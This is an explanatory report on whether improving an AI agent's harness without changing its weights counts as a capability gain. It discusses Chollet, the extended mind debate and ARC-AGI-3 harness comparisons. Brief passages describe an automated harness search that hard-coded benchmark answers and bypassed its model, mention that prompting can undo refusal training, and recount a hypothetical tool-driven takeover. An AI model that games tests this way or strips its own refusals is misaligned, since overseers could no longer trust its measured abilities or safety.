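# Leverage and intelligence: does improving an AI agent without changing its weights count as a capability gain?

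## Model weights, harness and policy: what changes and what stays fixed

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in steps, such as repairing a program or filling in a web form, by repeatedly calling a trained model and acting on its output. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software, instructions and stored notes around the model. Developers can improve an agent by training the model further or by reworking the harness and leaving the model unchanged. Reworking the harness alone often makes the agent score much higher on tests. Researchers disagree about whether such a rise is a gain in what the AI can do or only better use of an ability the model already had.

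### The weights

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine how it turns an input into an output. According to a 2024 report by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, developers set these numbers during training by running the model on many examples and adjusting the weights towards an objective. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, even as people use the model. Someone who asks a model a question on Monday and again on Friday is using the same weights both times, unless the developer has switched to a new version in between.

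While a language model processes a text, it keeps a store of intermediate results. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, that this store acts rather like a temporary change to the weights. That is one way to understand how a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. But the effect disappears with the text that caused it. "Fixed weights" refers to the numbers on disk, which only further training changes.

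### The harness

A language model does little on its own. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, describes the bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop, so it answers one prompt and stops. It can output a request to run a program, but other software has to run the program. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026), a blog post from the agent-software company LangChain, counts everything other than the model as harness.

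The harness includes the prompt, which holds standing instructions for every task. It also includes tools, such as a command line, a file editor or web search, which let the model's output affect the world. Memory is text that the harness stores outside the model and feeds back in when relevant. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the harness also needs rules for what to keep, summarise or drop as a job grows long (context management). Control code calls the model, passes on its requests, handles errors and determines when to stop. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared harnesses using data from a public leaderboard of agents, also count as part of the harness calls to other models and procedures that draw several answers from the model and keep the best one or take a majority vote.

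Sampling and voting use test-time compute, which is the computation used while a model works on a task rather than during training. Generating five answers to each question takes roughly five times as much compute as generating one.

Hugging Face's glossary reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that the model works from, and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that many products use "harness" for both. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that no definition is universally accepted. The broad sense of "harness" suits this question best, because any improvement must then come from either the weights or the harness. In this sense, "scaffold" means the same as "harness".

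*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, formally describes how the parts work together. At each step the harness builds a context, the text the model receives, from the history, files and plan so far. The model assigns probabilities to possible responses, and the system draws one of them as the next action. The harness carries out that action, collects the result, updates its records and checks whether to stop. If it doesn't stop, it builds the next context. The model is used at only one point in this loop, and the harness controls both its input and what happens to its output.

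### One policy from two sources

In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) write M for the model, H for the harness, and (M, H) for the agent. Test scores and policies are both properties of the pair. A policy is the agent's overall rule for turning what it observes into actions or, more exactly, the probability of each possible action in each situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

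A little notation shows why the policy can change while M does not. Let s be the state of the task so far, and C(s) the context that the harness builds from it. Write M(a | c) for the probability that the model produces action a when it receives context c. Leaving aside retries and other processing, the agent's policy π is

π(a | s) = M(a | C(s)).

If an engineer replaces C with C′, which adds the latest error messages to the context, the new policy is M(a | C′(s)). M is the same function with the same weights, but it receives a different input, so the agent acts differently.

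Changes on the output side do this too. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, a harness that draws five independent answers and takes the majority raises the agent's accuracy to about 84 percent. But if the model is right only 40 percent of the time, the same voting lowers the agent's accuracy to about 32 percent.

Saying that an agent's policy improved does not settle whether its model improved, because researchers use "policy" in different ways. Work on reinforcement learning often treats the model itself as the policy. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, separates improving a system's policy through training from improving its behaviour in deployment. Hugging Face's glossary, by contrast, places only part of the policy in the weights and treats the resulting behaviour as dependent on the harness too.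 Ren and colleagues likewise write the policy as a function of both the weights and the harness. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about a new prompt and still disagree about whether it improved the policy.

A change counts as a change to H only if it lasts beyond the current task. An agent that tries another command after an error message has changed only the temporary state of that run, which Ren and colleagues distinguish from the agent's configuration. If it writes what it learned into a notes file that the harness loads at the start of every later task, it has changed H, so an agent can alter its own harness during ordinary use.

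### Leverage and intelligence

To separate the sources of improvement, this report uses "leverage" to mean improvement in what a system achieves while the model's weights stay fixed. It uses "intelligence" to mean what the weights store, which changes only when someone trains them. This is much narrower than the everyday meaning of "intelligence".

This report pairs "leverage" with "intelligence" for convenience. The pairing is not established terminology, though each term has informal precedents. A section heading in Gradient Flow's newsletter article *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* places "the leverage" in the harness. Trivedy writes that the model "contains the intelligence" and that the harness makes it useful. Weng (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement*, contrasts the "harness layer" with "core intelligence".

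Research papers more often use terms other than "leverage", with slightly different meanings. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) uses "harness gain", which specifies only where the improvement came from. Gundlach and colleagues use a broader term, "post-training enhancement", from a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues that counted scaffolding as one of several such enhancements. "Elicitation" means getting a model to show, or show more reliably, an ability it already has. Unlike "leverage", it therefore implies that the model had the ability before its score rose.

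### From 40 tasks to 60

Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks, then solves 60 after an engineer changes the harness but not the model's weights, and repeated runs rule out luck. Zhang and colleagues reason that when the model and the grading stay fixed, a change in results is due to the harness, so all 20 extra tasks are leverage. This identifies the harness as the cause but not what kind of cause it is, and at least four explanations fit the results.

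When a harness change raises a score, the model may already have been solving the extra tasks, but in a form the grader could not accept. Automatic graders look for an answer in a particular file or format, and they mark a correct answer given any other way as a failure. Wang and colleagues ran five models under five harnesses and found that the harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer at all than in accuracy on the questions they all answered. When Zhang and colleagues had MiniMax M2.5 revise its own harness, one change it settled on was to create the required output files earlier. Format also affects safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports differences of about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items, and attributes them to the whole test procedure, including the grading method, rather than to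 any change in the model's underlying safety.

The score may also rise because the system tries more often. If each of the 100 tasks has a 40 percent chance of success on any attempt, attempts are independent, and the harness can reliably check answers, say by running a program's tests, then one retry after each failure raises the expected score from 40 to 64. Each individual attempt is still no more likely to succeed. But the original score of 40 could also come from a model that always solves the same 40 tasks and never the other 60, in which case retrying adds nothing.

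A third possibility is that the agent can now reach information it lacked. Trivedy observes that a model has no knowledge beyond its weights and its current context, so a model whose training ended before a software library changed cannot use the new version correctly unless something supplies the documentation. In other cases the agent has the information in its files but cannot read it all at once. Some tasks in Wang and colleagues' study ask a short factual question about a patient whose history spans 70 to 100 recorded conversations, more than fits in one context window. A model that fails such a question with a poor search method can answer it with a good one. The model still has to interpret what the search returns, so success depends on both.

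Finally, the harness may contain the answers. Ding and colleagues describe an automatic search for better harnesses on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent must, for example, cool an object and put it somewhere. For a model with only 0.8 billion weights, the search turned a 66-line harness into a 503-line one that succeeded on every task used in the search. The new code never called the model. It relied on a table of 47 kinds of object and their likely locations, along with fixed recipes, such as using the fridge to cool something and the microwave to heat it. In other runs, on a mathematics test, the search hard-coded an answer option that was repeatedly correct.

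A harness can also supply a method, which is more useful than a list of answers. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model studied a type of task, mostly questions about what characters in a story believe, and wrote what it found, such as a way to track who believes what, into a harness for a weaker model. According to the paper, this kind of scaffolding "does not replace raw reasoning capability; it reallocates it". That seems the right description of the combined system, because the weaker model's weights are unchanged and the new insight came from the stronger model's weights through the harness.

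These explanations seem to need different names because the gains would respond differently to changed conditions. A formatting fix should keep working on 100 fresh tasks of the same kind, while a table of answers may be useless. If the operator allows only one attempt per task, the gain from retries disappears, but the gain from document search may remain. If the operator puts a weaker model into each harness, the agent that never calls its model will score the same, which is good evidence that its score never measured the model.

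### When to test again, and what to extrapolate

Whether a better harness counts as a more capable AI affects when developers should repeat their safety tests. If a rule required new tests only after training, developers could change the harness without retesting. *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that one type of harness lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points across four tests with no change in weights. This harness splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls of the model and merges the replies. Much of the drop occurred because the splitting step left out the multiple-choice options before the question reached the model. But requiring a full set of tests after every prompt edit would be impractical, because developers edit prompts so often.

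How to respond to a gain depends partly on its cause. If a formatting fix reveals 20 tasks that the model could already do, the earlier test underestimated the model, and earlier tests of dangerous abilities may have done the same. If the gain comes from retries, the results hold only up to a certain budget, and someone willing to spend more may get further. New tools or information can let the agent take actions it couldn't take before, so it needs new tests. If the gain comes from a table of benchmark answers, it is mostly a reason to distrust the benchmark.

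Forecasters have a similar problem, because some gains can continue for longer than others. A formatting gain can happen only once, since there is nothing left to fix when every answer is readable. Retries can continue for as long as someone pays for them, but their returns shrink as the solvable tasks run out. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if harness design has much room for innovation, people will need to track its progress alongside that of models. If it has little, there should be a burst of short-term gains and not much afterward. Trivedy and Weng expect models to absorb some of what harnesses do today, as happened when better training made many prompting tricks unnecessary. In that case, some of the current leverage will later be built into the weights, and a forecast that projects the two trends separately and adds them will count the same improvement twice.

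## Whether a capability belongs to the model or to the whole system

Suppose an agent solves 40 tasks with its old harness and 60 with a new one. Whether it has gained a capability depends on what people mean by the word. Some apply it to the model alone, and others to the whole system of model and harness. A third group treats a capability as a disposition, meaning what the model would do under suitable conditions, even if no one has provided them yet.

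### Capability as a property of the model

The argument for attaching capability to the model runs as follows.

1. A thing's capabilities come from the thing itself, so success that somebody else supplied does not count towards them.
2. The harness comes from outside the model, usually from engineers.
3. Changing the harness leaves the weights as they were.
4. The model is therefore no more capable after the change than before it.

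*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defends something close to the first step. Chollet objects to judging AI systems by their skill at a chosen task, such as chess or a video game, because developers can raise that skill by writing their own knowledge into the program or training it on more data, without making the system better at anything else. Suppose an engineer solves an IQ test puzzle and writes the solution down as a program. The program passes the test, but Chollet says that the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. He compares the program to the ink and paper that record a proof.

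Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a stated range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the new situations differ from those it has met (the generalisation difficulty). If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Chollet also proposes a strict standard for novelty, "developer-aware generalization", which is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. An agent can easily fail this standard when an engineer has studied the test tasks and tuned the harness to them.

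*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) applies this reasoning to harnesses. The paper, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The foundation excludes harnesses built for these games from its official scores because it does not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" them. It also has a practical reason, which is that in early tests a handcrafted harness greatly improved a model's results on one game but did not help the same model on another.

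But developers supplied the weights as well. Chollet is as suspicious of skill gained from training data as of skill written in by hand. He imagines a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With enough recorded play, such a table could master any video game, but it would fail in any situation unlike those it had stored. He also gives a real example, OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its release to the public, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it. If skill gained from training data does not count, then much of what the weights store does not count either.

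Chollet doesn't draw a boundary around the weights either. In his formal scheme, an "intelligent system" produces a "skill program", which is a frozen solution to a particular task. In one of his examples, a training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. A model with fixed weights then looks more like the product of an intelligent system than like the system itself. An agent that keeps notes and adjusts to feedback on an unfamiliar task fits the description better, even though part of what changes is in its harness.

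The ARC Prize Foundation also draws the boundary outside the weights, at a company's general-purpose API, the interface through which other software calls a model. It tests whatever answers through that API and accepts that the company may be running its own tools behind it. It also expects the most general harness ideas to end up behind the API. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Outside researchers first applied the technique to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its model o1, so the same idea counted first as part of the harness and later as part of the model.

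A defender of the model account can reply that special preparation for a task matters more than where the improvement is located. A model uses the same weights for every task it attempts, while hints about one game help only with that game. This is a good reason to discount the hints, but it applies equally to weights trained on thousands of imitation test questions, and it doesn't apply to a harness that helps with long jobs of every kind. The argument therefore supports a distinction between narrow and general gains, whether they come from the weights or from the rest of the system.

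Chollet's definition may also not be the right one for "capability". He says that it is not the "one true" definition and that he wants something useful for guiding research. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker accepts efficient skill acquisition as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. The definition is far from what matters in safety testing. Someone who wants an AI to help break into a computer network cares whether it works, and has no reason to care how efficiently it learned to do so or whether an engineer wrote half the method into the harness.

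### Capability as a property of the whole system

According to the second account, a capability to do a task belongs to whatever does the task. Only the system as a whole can open a file, run a test and repair a program. If a better harness lets the system repair programs it could not repair before, the system has gained a capability. The 20 extra tasks are therefore a real gain on this account, even though the weights, which are only one component of the system, stayed the same.

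Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare three ways of judging whether a shape on a screen will fit a slot. A person can rotate the shape in their imagination, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or use a future brain implant that rotates it as fast as the button does. Most people would call the first and third cases thinking. The button does the same job as the implant, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers conclude that we should count a process outside the head as thinking if we would count it as thinking inside the head. This is known as the parity principle.

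The button exists in the video game Tetris, where players can turn a falling piece on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, but need about 1,000 to turn it in their heads. Clark and Chalmers take these figures from the cognitive scientists Kirsh and Maglio, who found that players often rotate a piece to find out whether it fits, before they have decided where to put it.

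Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and consults it as other people consult their memories. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he reads that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Clark and Chalmers say that he believed this before he opened the notebook, just as a woman with an ordinary memory believes it before she recalls it. They then imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook gives 51st Street by mistake. Twin Otto believes the museum is on 51st Street and goes there instead. Two agents with identical weights and different memory files differ in much the same way. One can finish a job that the other gets wrong, and even a full inspection of the weights would not reveal why.

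Clark and Chalmers count only some of the things a person uses as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he consults it constantly, has it easily to hand, and trusts its contents without checking. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary. A notes file that the harness loads at the start of every task clearly meets the conditions of constant use and easy access. Automatic trust is more doubtful, since a model may ignore a note or contradict it. A web page that an agent finds once and never opens again meets hardly any of the conditions, and Clark and Chalmers expect that the internet does not meet them for most people.

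Adams and Aizawa reply in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that a close working connection between two things doesn't make one a part of the other. Nerve cells drive muscles, but nobody thinks they are part of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy, and illustrate it with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. To show that a notebook is part of a mind, they say, one would need a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes any process a case of thinking, and would then have to show that the notebook has it.

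Adams and Aizawa offer their own criterion for what counts as thinking, while granting that psychology has no settled theory. On their account, thinking involves states whose meaning does not depend on social convention, unlike the meaning of a stop sign or a written word. It also involves particular kinds of causal process that, as far as the evidence goes, occur in brains and not in tools. Clark had suggested that some general description, perhaps in terms of storing, transforming and retrieving information, might cover both Otto's brain and his notebook. Adams and Aizawa reply that a DVD player also processes information, but quite differently from a brain. They say this difference explains why brains can handle language, recognise faces and drive cars, while devices such as phones and personal computers cannot. Computers now do all three, so these examples no longer support the argument,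 although computers may still do them by different means from the brain.

The dispute about minds remains open. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) defends the extended mind against both of Adams and Aizawa's charges. But the system account of capability can hold even if Adams and Aizawa are right. A builder with a crane can lift ten tonnes even though the crane is not a muscle. In the same way, a model with a file search can answer questions about a long medical history whether or not searching files is a kind of thinking. Their objection does block the inference, which people often make without noticing, from "the system can now do this" to "the model has become more intelligent".

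Clark and Chalmers discuss another worry that also applies to AI, which is that the mind proper may be only the portable abilities a person takes everywhere, and everything else an add-on that can go missing. They grant that the portable abilities are interesting in their own right, but reply that what matters is reliable access. An engineer who always carries a slide rule has that access, and brains also lose abilities temporarily, in sleep or drunkenness. In an AI product, the harness is reliably available because the company ships it with the model. It may not be for a model whose weights anyone can download, since each user can build a different harness. A buyer of the product should want to know what the system can do. A regulator considering the release of weights also needs to know about the portable part, including what it could do in someone else's harness.

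A harder problem for the system account is deciding where the system stops. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, warns that arguments from parity of function risk "cognitive bloat", in which more and more of the surroundings become part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers accept some of this, allowing that one partner in a close couple may serve as the other's memory, and that a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about favourite meals. By the same reasoning, if a harness passes hard questions to a stronger model, the combined system has whatever abilities the stronger model provides. The household-robot harness was also part of a very capable system on this account, even though it learned to succeed without ever calling its model.

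Testers can draw the line by convention, counting whatever they hold fixed across all their tests as part of what they are testing and whatever they vary as part of its circumstances. If a company always runs its model with the same memory and tools, it makes sense to test them together and to treat a new memory as a new system. This convention keeps the boundary from moving during a comparison. But the line then depends on the tester's purposes, so two laboratories could report different capabilities for the same weights and both be correct.

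### Capability as a disposition

We say that a pianist still has the ability to play while she is asleep, and that sugar in a dry jar is soluble, because of what would happen in the right circumstances. A recent philosophical account, the conditional analysis of model abilities, applies this idea to AI models. It identifies a model by its weights and architecture, and treats prompts, sampling methods and surrounding software as background conditions.

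Capability has to mean reliable success rather than a single success, because even a program that picks words at random would occasionally produce a correct proof. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. A single failure may come from an ambiguous question, an unlucky sample or a grader that misread the answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a given task within a fixed computing budget. If that probability is practically zero, the task is out of reach. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, δ, the model has the capability. If it falls in between, the model sometimes solves the task and sometimes fails.

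Requiring reliable success under a given set of conditions is still wrong, because those conditions may be poor. A model that fails when given only a question may succeed when it also sees a few worked examples. So in the next version, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. Most people in machine learning seem to mean this when they talk about eliciting a capability.

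It has a loophole, though. Suppose a prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever anyone asks, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without adding anything. To exclude such cases, the conditional analysis adds a requirement about what the output is directed at. For a model M and a task φ, it comes to this:

M can do φ if and only if there are background conditions in which, reliably across instances of φ, M succeeds at φ if its output is best explained as being directed at φ.

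"Directed at" is a weaker substitute for "trying" that doesn't require the model to have intentions. Researchers can test for it by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model that repeats 57 fails when the numbers change, and a model that has memorised a benchmark fails similarly on questions it has not seen. The test is imperfect. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input should change the output, and no behavioural test can separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs. In those cases researchers may have to look inside the model.

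Separating trying from succeeding helps to explain harness gains. Leaving lucky answers aside,

success rate = share of tasks attempted × success rate when attempting.

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 might be attempting half the tasks and succeeding at 80 percent of those. If a clearer prompt leads it to attempt 75 percent of the tasks and its success rate on those stays the same, its score rises to 60. Another agent could make the same jump while attempting every task both times, because it succeeds more often. Worked examples in a prompt often increase attempts by making clear which task to do, while chain-of-thought prompting increases the success rate. Training can also change how often a model attempts tasks without changing its ability. A model trained to refuse harmful requests attempts them less often, but a well-chosen prompt or a little further training can often undo the refusals,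 which suggests that the model kept the ability even though its weights changed.

The account also applies to harnesses that reduce what a system can do. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer before it reaches the user, the system cannot produce harmful answers in that setting. The model still can, and those answers would reach the user if someone removed the filter.

But the definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, and a prompt that nobody has written yet still counts. This has the odd consequence that a new harness can never give the model a capability. It can only reveal one that the model has had since training ended. It also becomes very hard to show that a model lacks an ability, since the next prompt might bring it out. Defenders can reply that the same is true of other dispositions, and that a long and varied search that finds nothing is good evidence of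 absence. On this view, the facts about the model are fixed, while our knowledge of them improves. That is reasonable for a prompt that clears up a misunderstanding, but much less convincing for a harness that supplies a method the model would never have produced.

### Which prompts and tools count as suitable

If every prompt and tool counts as suitable, the dispositional account risks crediting almost every model with almost every ability. The requirement about trying solves this problem for prompts that simply contain the answer, but not for tools. A model with a calculator will change its answers when the numbers change and keep them when only the wording changes, so it passes the test for addition even though the calculator does the adding.

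Methods are a harder case than tools because the model carries them out itself. Any computer program can be broken down into very simple steps. Suppose a harness stores the working memory of a strong chess program and, at each step, has the model look up one entry in a short table and copy out the result. Given enough time, a model that could do little more than read a table would play chess as well as the program. Its moves would depend on the position and not on how the request was phrased, so under an unrestricted account the model would have to count as a strong chess player.

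Requiring reliability is of limited help. If the model copies each step correctly 99.9 percent of the time and errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake about 37 percent of the time, and 10,000 steps less than once in 20,000 tries. But the harness could ask for each step several times and take the majority answer. Errors would then be far rarer, and the system could play chess again, using several times as much computation.

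So the account needs limits on B. One option is to admit only the conditions that could arise where people will use the model. A visitor to a company's website can change the prompt and little else, while someone who has downloaded the weights can change everything, so the same model may have an ability in one setting and lack it in the other. Another option is to exclude conditions that supply the method. This matches the intuition about chess, but it is hard to apply because a worked example or a good textbook also supplies part of a method.

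A limit on resources is easier to measure. A tester can fix the number of model calls, the money or the computing time, and see what the model can do within that limit. Suppose a model solves a task in 5 percent of attempts, and having the capability means succeeding at least 50 percent of the time. The model falls short with one attempt, but passes if it gets 50 independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, because it then succeeds about 92 percent of the time. Testers can also measure how much further training it takes to bring out an ability, and treat that as a sign of how accessible the ability already was. The chess player fails under any sensible limit on resources, since it needs a huge number of calls to do what a small program does with very little computing.

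With such limits the account is no longer trivial, but a capability then has to be stated along with its conditions. For example, other people can check the claim "This model can find the bug with a file search and ten attempts", but without the conditions they would have to guess what help the model had. Stating the conditions removes much of the disagreement between the three accounts, because a defender of the system account would report the same thing as a fact about the system.

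### Engelbart's tools and the unchanged brain

Even if everyone described capabilities in the same way, people would still disagree about how much an unchanged mind can achieve with better tools. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in November 2008. Their example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse.

Engelbart proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to "augment human intellect". His definition of the phrase, quoted in Nielsen's slides for a discussion of the proposal (2015), begins with "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation". Engelbart was already using "capability" in the system sense, for a person together with computers, methods and notation. He also expected the tools to help their makers build better tools. In 1968 his team showed about 1,000 computer professionals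 a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

Hanson described an imaginary company whose tools would improve one another in a rapid burst until the company could more or less take over the world. He then offered Engelbart as the real person who had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw early that computer tools could improve one another, foresaw many of the details, and led a skilled team for years. He never claimed that his team might take over the world, but Hanson asked what odds an observer at the time should have given that outcome. This looked like a good occasion for a takeoff driven by tools, if one was ever likely, but none happened.

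Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. The mouse made people more productive, but not much better at finding further ways to increase productivity. A few days later he made a more general claim. According to *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, a forum post summarising it, a process that is good at improving other processes should either stall or accelerate rapidly when applied to itself, and is very unlikely to produce steady progress at a human pace.

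Some arithmetic shows why he expected the extremes. Suppose a first improvement adds 10 points, and each improvement makes possible another r times as large. If r is 0.2, the later improvements add 2 points, then 0.4, and so on, and the total never passes 12.5. If r is 1.1, each improvement is larger than the last and the total grows without limit. Steady progress requires r to stay very close to 1, which would be a coincidence unless something were holding it there.

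Computing since 1968 fits neither extreme very well. Engineers design each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous one, so the tools have helped improve themselves for decades, but at a pace people could follow. Yudkowsky could explain this by pointing to the human brain, which he regarded as the source of discovery and which, he argued around 2006, people had never rewritten. A fixed part can set a hard limit. If half of a researcher's time goes on thinking that no tool can speed up, perfect tools for everything else will at most double the pace of research. Chollet similarly remarks that outside resources make human intellect more general, but only incrementally.

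The dispute applies fairly directly to AI agents, with the weights in place of the brain. But Engelbart's story is weak evidence about how it will turn out for them. His tools were held back in part because people never took up the one-handed keyboard his team expected them to learn, and because new ways of working are hard to sell. An agent can start using a new tool as soon as someone installs it. Whether it can keep finding better tools with the same weights depends on how much its model limits the work, which has to be determined by experiment.

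### Four questions that experiments can answer

The most useful test of a harness gain is probably whether it transfers. Researchers can freeze the new harness and run it on tasks its designers never saw, first of the same kind and then of other kinds. They can also run it with other models. If the gain holds across many kinds of task, it is hard to dismiss as special preparation, which was the best reason for excluding harnesses from capability. If the gain appears with one model and vanishes with others, the harness may only be correcting that model's bad habits, such as stopping too early.

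It also matters whether the system now solves tasks that it could not solve before, or solves the same tasks more often. These are hard to tell apart, because failure in a limited number of attempts does not prove that success was impossible. If the old system fails a task 200 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 1.5 percent, but a system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would also fail 200 times in a row about 82 percent of the time. Anyone claiming a new ability should therefore report how many attempts the old system had.

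People often compare harnesses without giving them the same number of model calls. If the new harness makes five times as many calls, the old one should get five times as many too, perhaps as repeated attempts. Any remaining advantage comes from the new harness's design. The comparison should also include the cost of finding the harness. A search that costs $1,000 adds $100 per task if the harness solves ten tasks, but only ten cents if it solves 10,000.

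The answer also depends on who or what supplied the insight. An experimenter can remove an engineer's hints and measure how much of the gain remains, or compare harnesses written by an engineer, a stronger model and the agent's own model. If the insight came from an engineer, Chollet's reason for discounting the gain applies in full. If it came from a stronger model, the gain belongs to the combined system, as with the belief-tracking harness described earlier. The most difficult case is a model that improves its own harness by working from its own failures on tasks that no developer had studied, because very little of that gain came from outside. In Chollet's scheme, the model and its search would together be the intelligent system, and the finished harness would be a skill program which that system had produced.

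## How much a harness changes the score of a fixed model

The simplest way to measure leverage is to run one model in two harnesses on the same tasks. Testers have done this with many models, and the score differences range from almost nothing to 80 percentage points. Some of the largest come from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of games without instructions.

### The games and the efficiency score

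Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player sees the grid, takes one action and sees what changes. Depending on the game, the actions can include five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Later levels combine rules that the player had to work out in earlier ones, so the player needs to remember them. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation kept only games that at least two out of ten members of the public could finish the first time they saw them.

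The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful human completes a level in h actions and the AI completes it in a actions, the level score is

(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more than early ones. The foundation averages the results over all games and calls the total Relative Human Action Efficiency.

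Because of the squaring, a model well below the human level can triple its score without solving any more levels, by completing the same ones with 42 percent fewer actions. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a harness can let the model reason, take notes or run a simulation between moves without lowering the score.

### Lost reasoning and OpenAI's two settings

The foundation's official test used a harness in the broad sense, consisting of a short prompt and some rules about what the model would see on each turn, although the foundation originally described the test as using no harness. In the prompt, the foundation told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn.

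Current models usually write a long stretch of private reasoning before they reply, and the harness discarded this reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh on every turn.

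The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 40 past grids. In a long game, it would eventually no longer see the moves from which it had learned the rules.

GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8 percent, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. In July 2026 the company ran the public games again with two changes. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which means summarising a conversation that has grown too long. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text that models generate). OpenAI estimates that the average human tester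 scored 48 percent on the same games.

With its earlier reasoning in view, the model spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. The new harness used fewer tokens, so the higher score can't have come from more computation. OpenAI did not publish separate scores for the two settings, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores for its own model, and it ran this test on games that anyone can study. But neither setting contains any information about the games, and the new harness mostly gave the model its own earlier work. OpenAI also uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, so Chollet's objection to knowledge that an engineer supplies for a particular test has little force here.

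OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the original harness removed information and also put the model in conditions unlike its training. It is not entirely clear how much each of these contributed to the large drop in score. A model that had learned to write everything important into its visible replies might have lost less.

### GPT-6 Astra at equal reasoning effort

The foundation itself ran a better test in September 2026. It ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on its semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that it uses to test commercial models. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context-management features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

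ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports in its summary the model's best score in each harness, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. These scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies. Comparing scores at the same setting gives a fairer measure of the harness's effect.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
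|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

With the better harness, the model scored about 36 points higher at the maximum setting and about 45 points higher at the high setting. The better harness also cost less at every setting. The foundation uses a single run for each official score, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column may be due to chance, but the differences between the columns are far too large to be explained that way.

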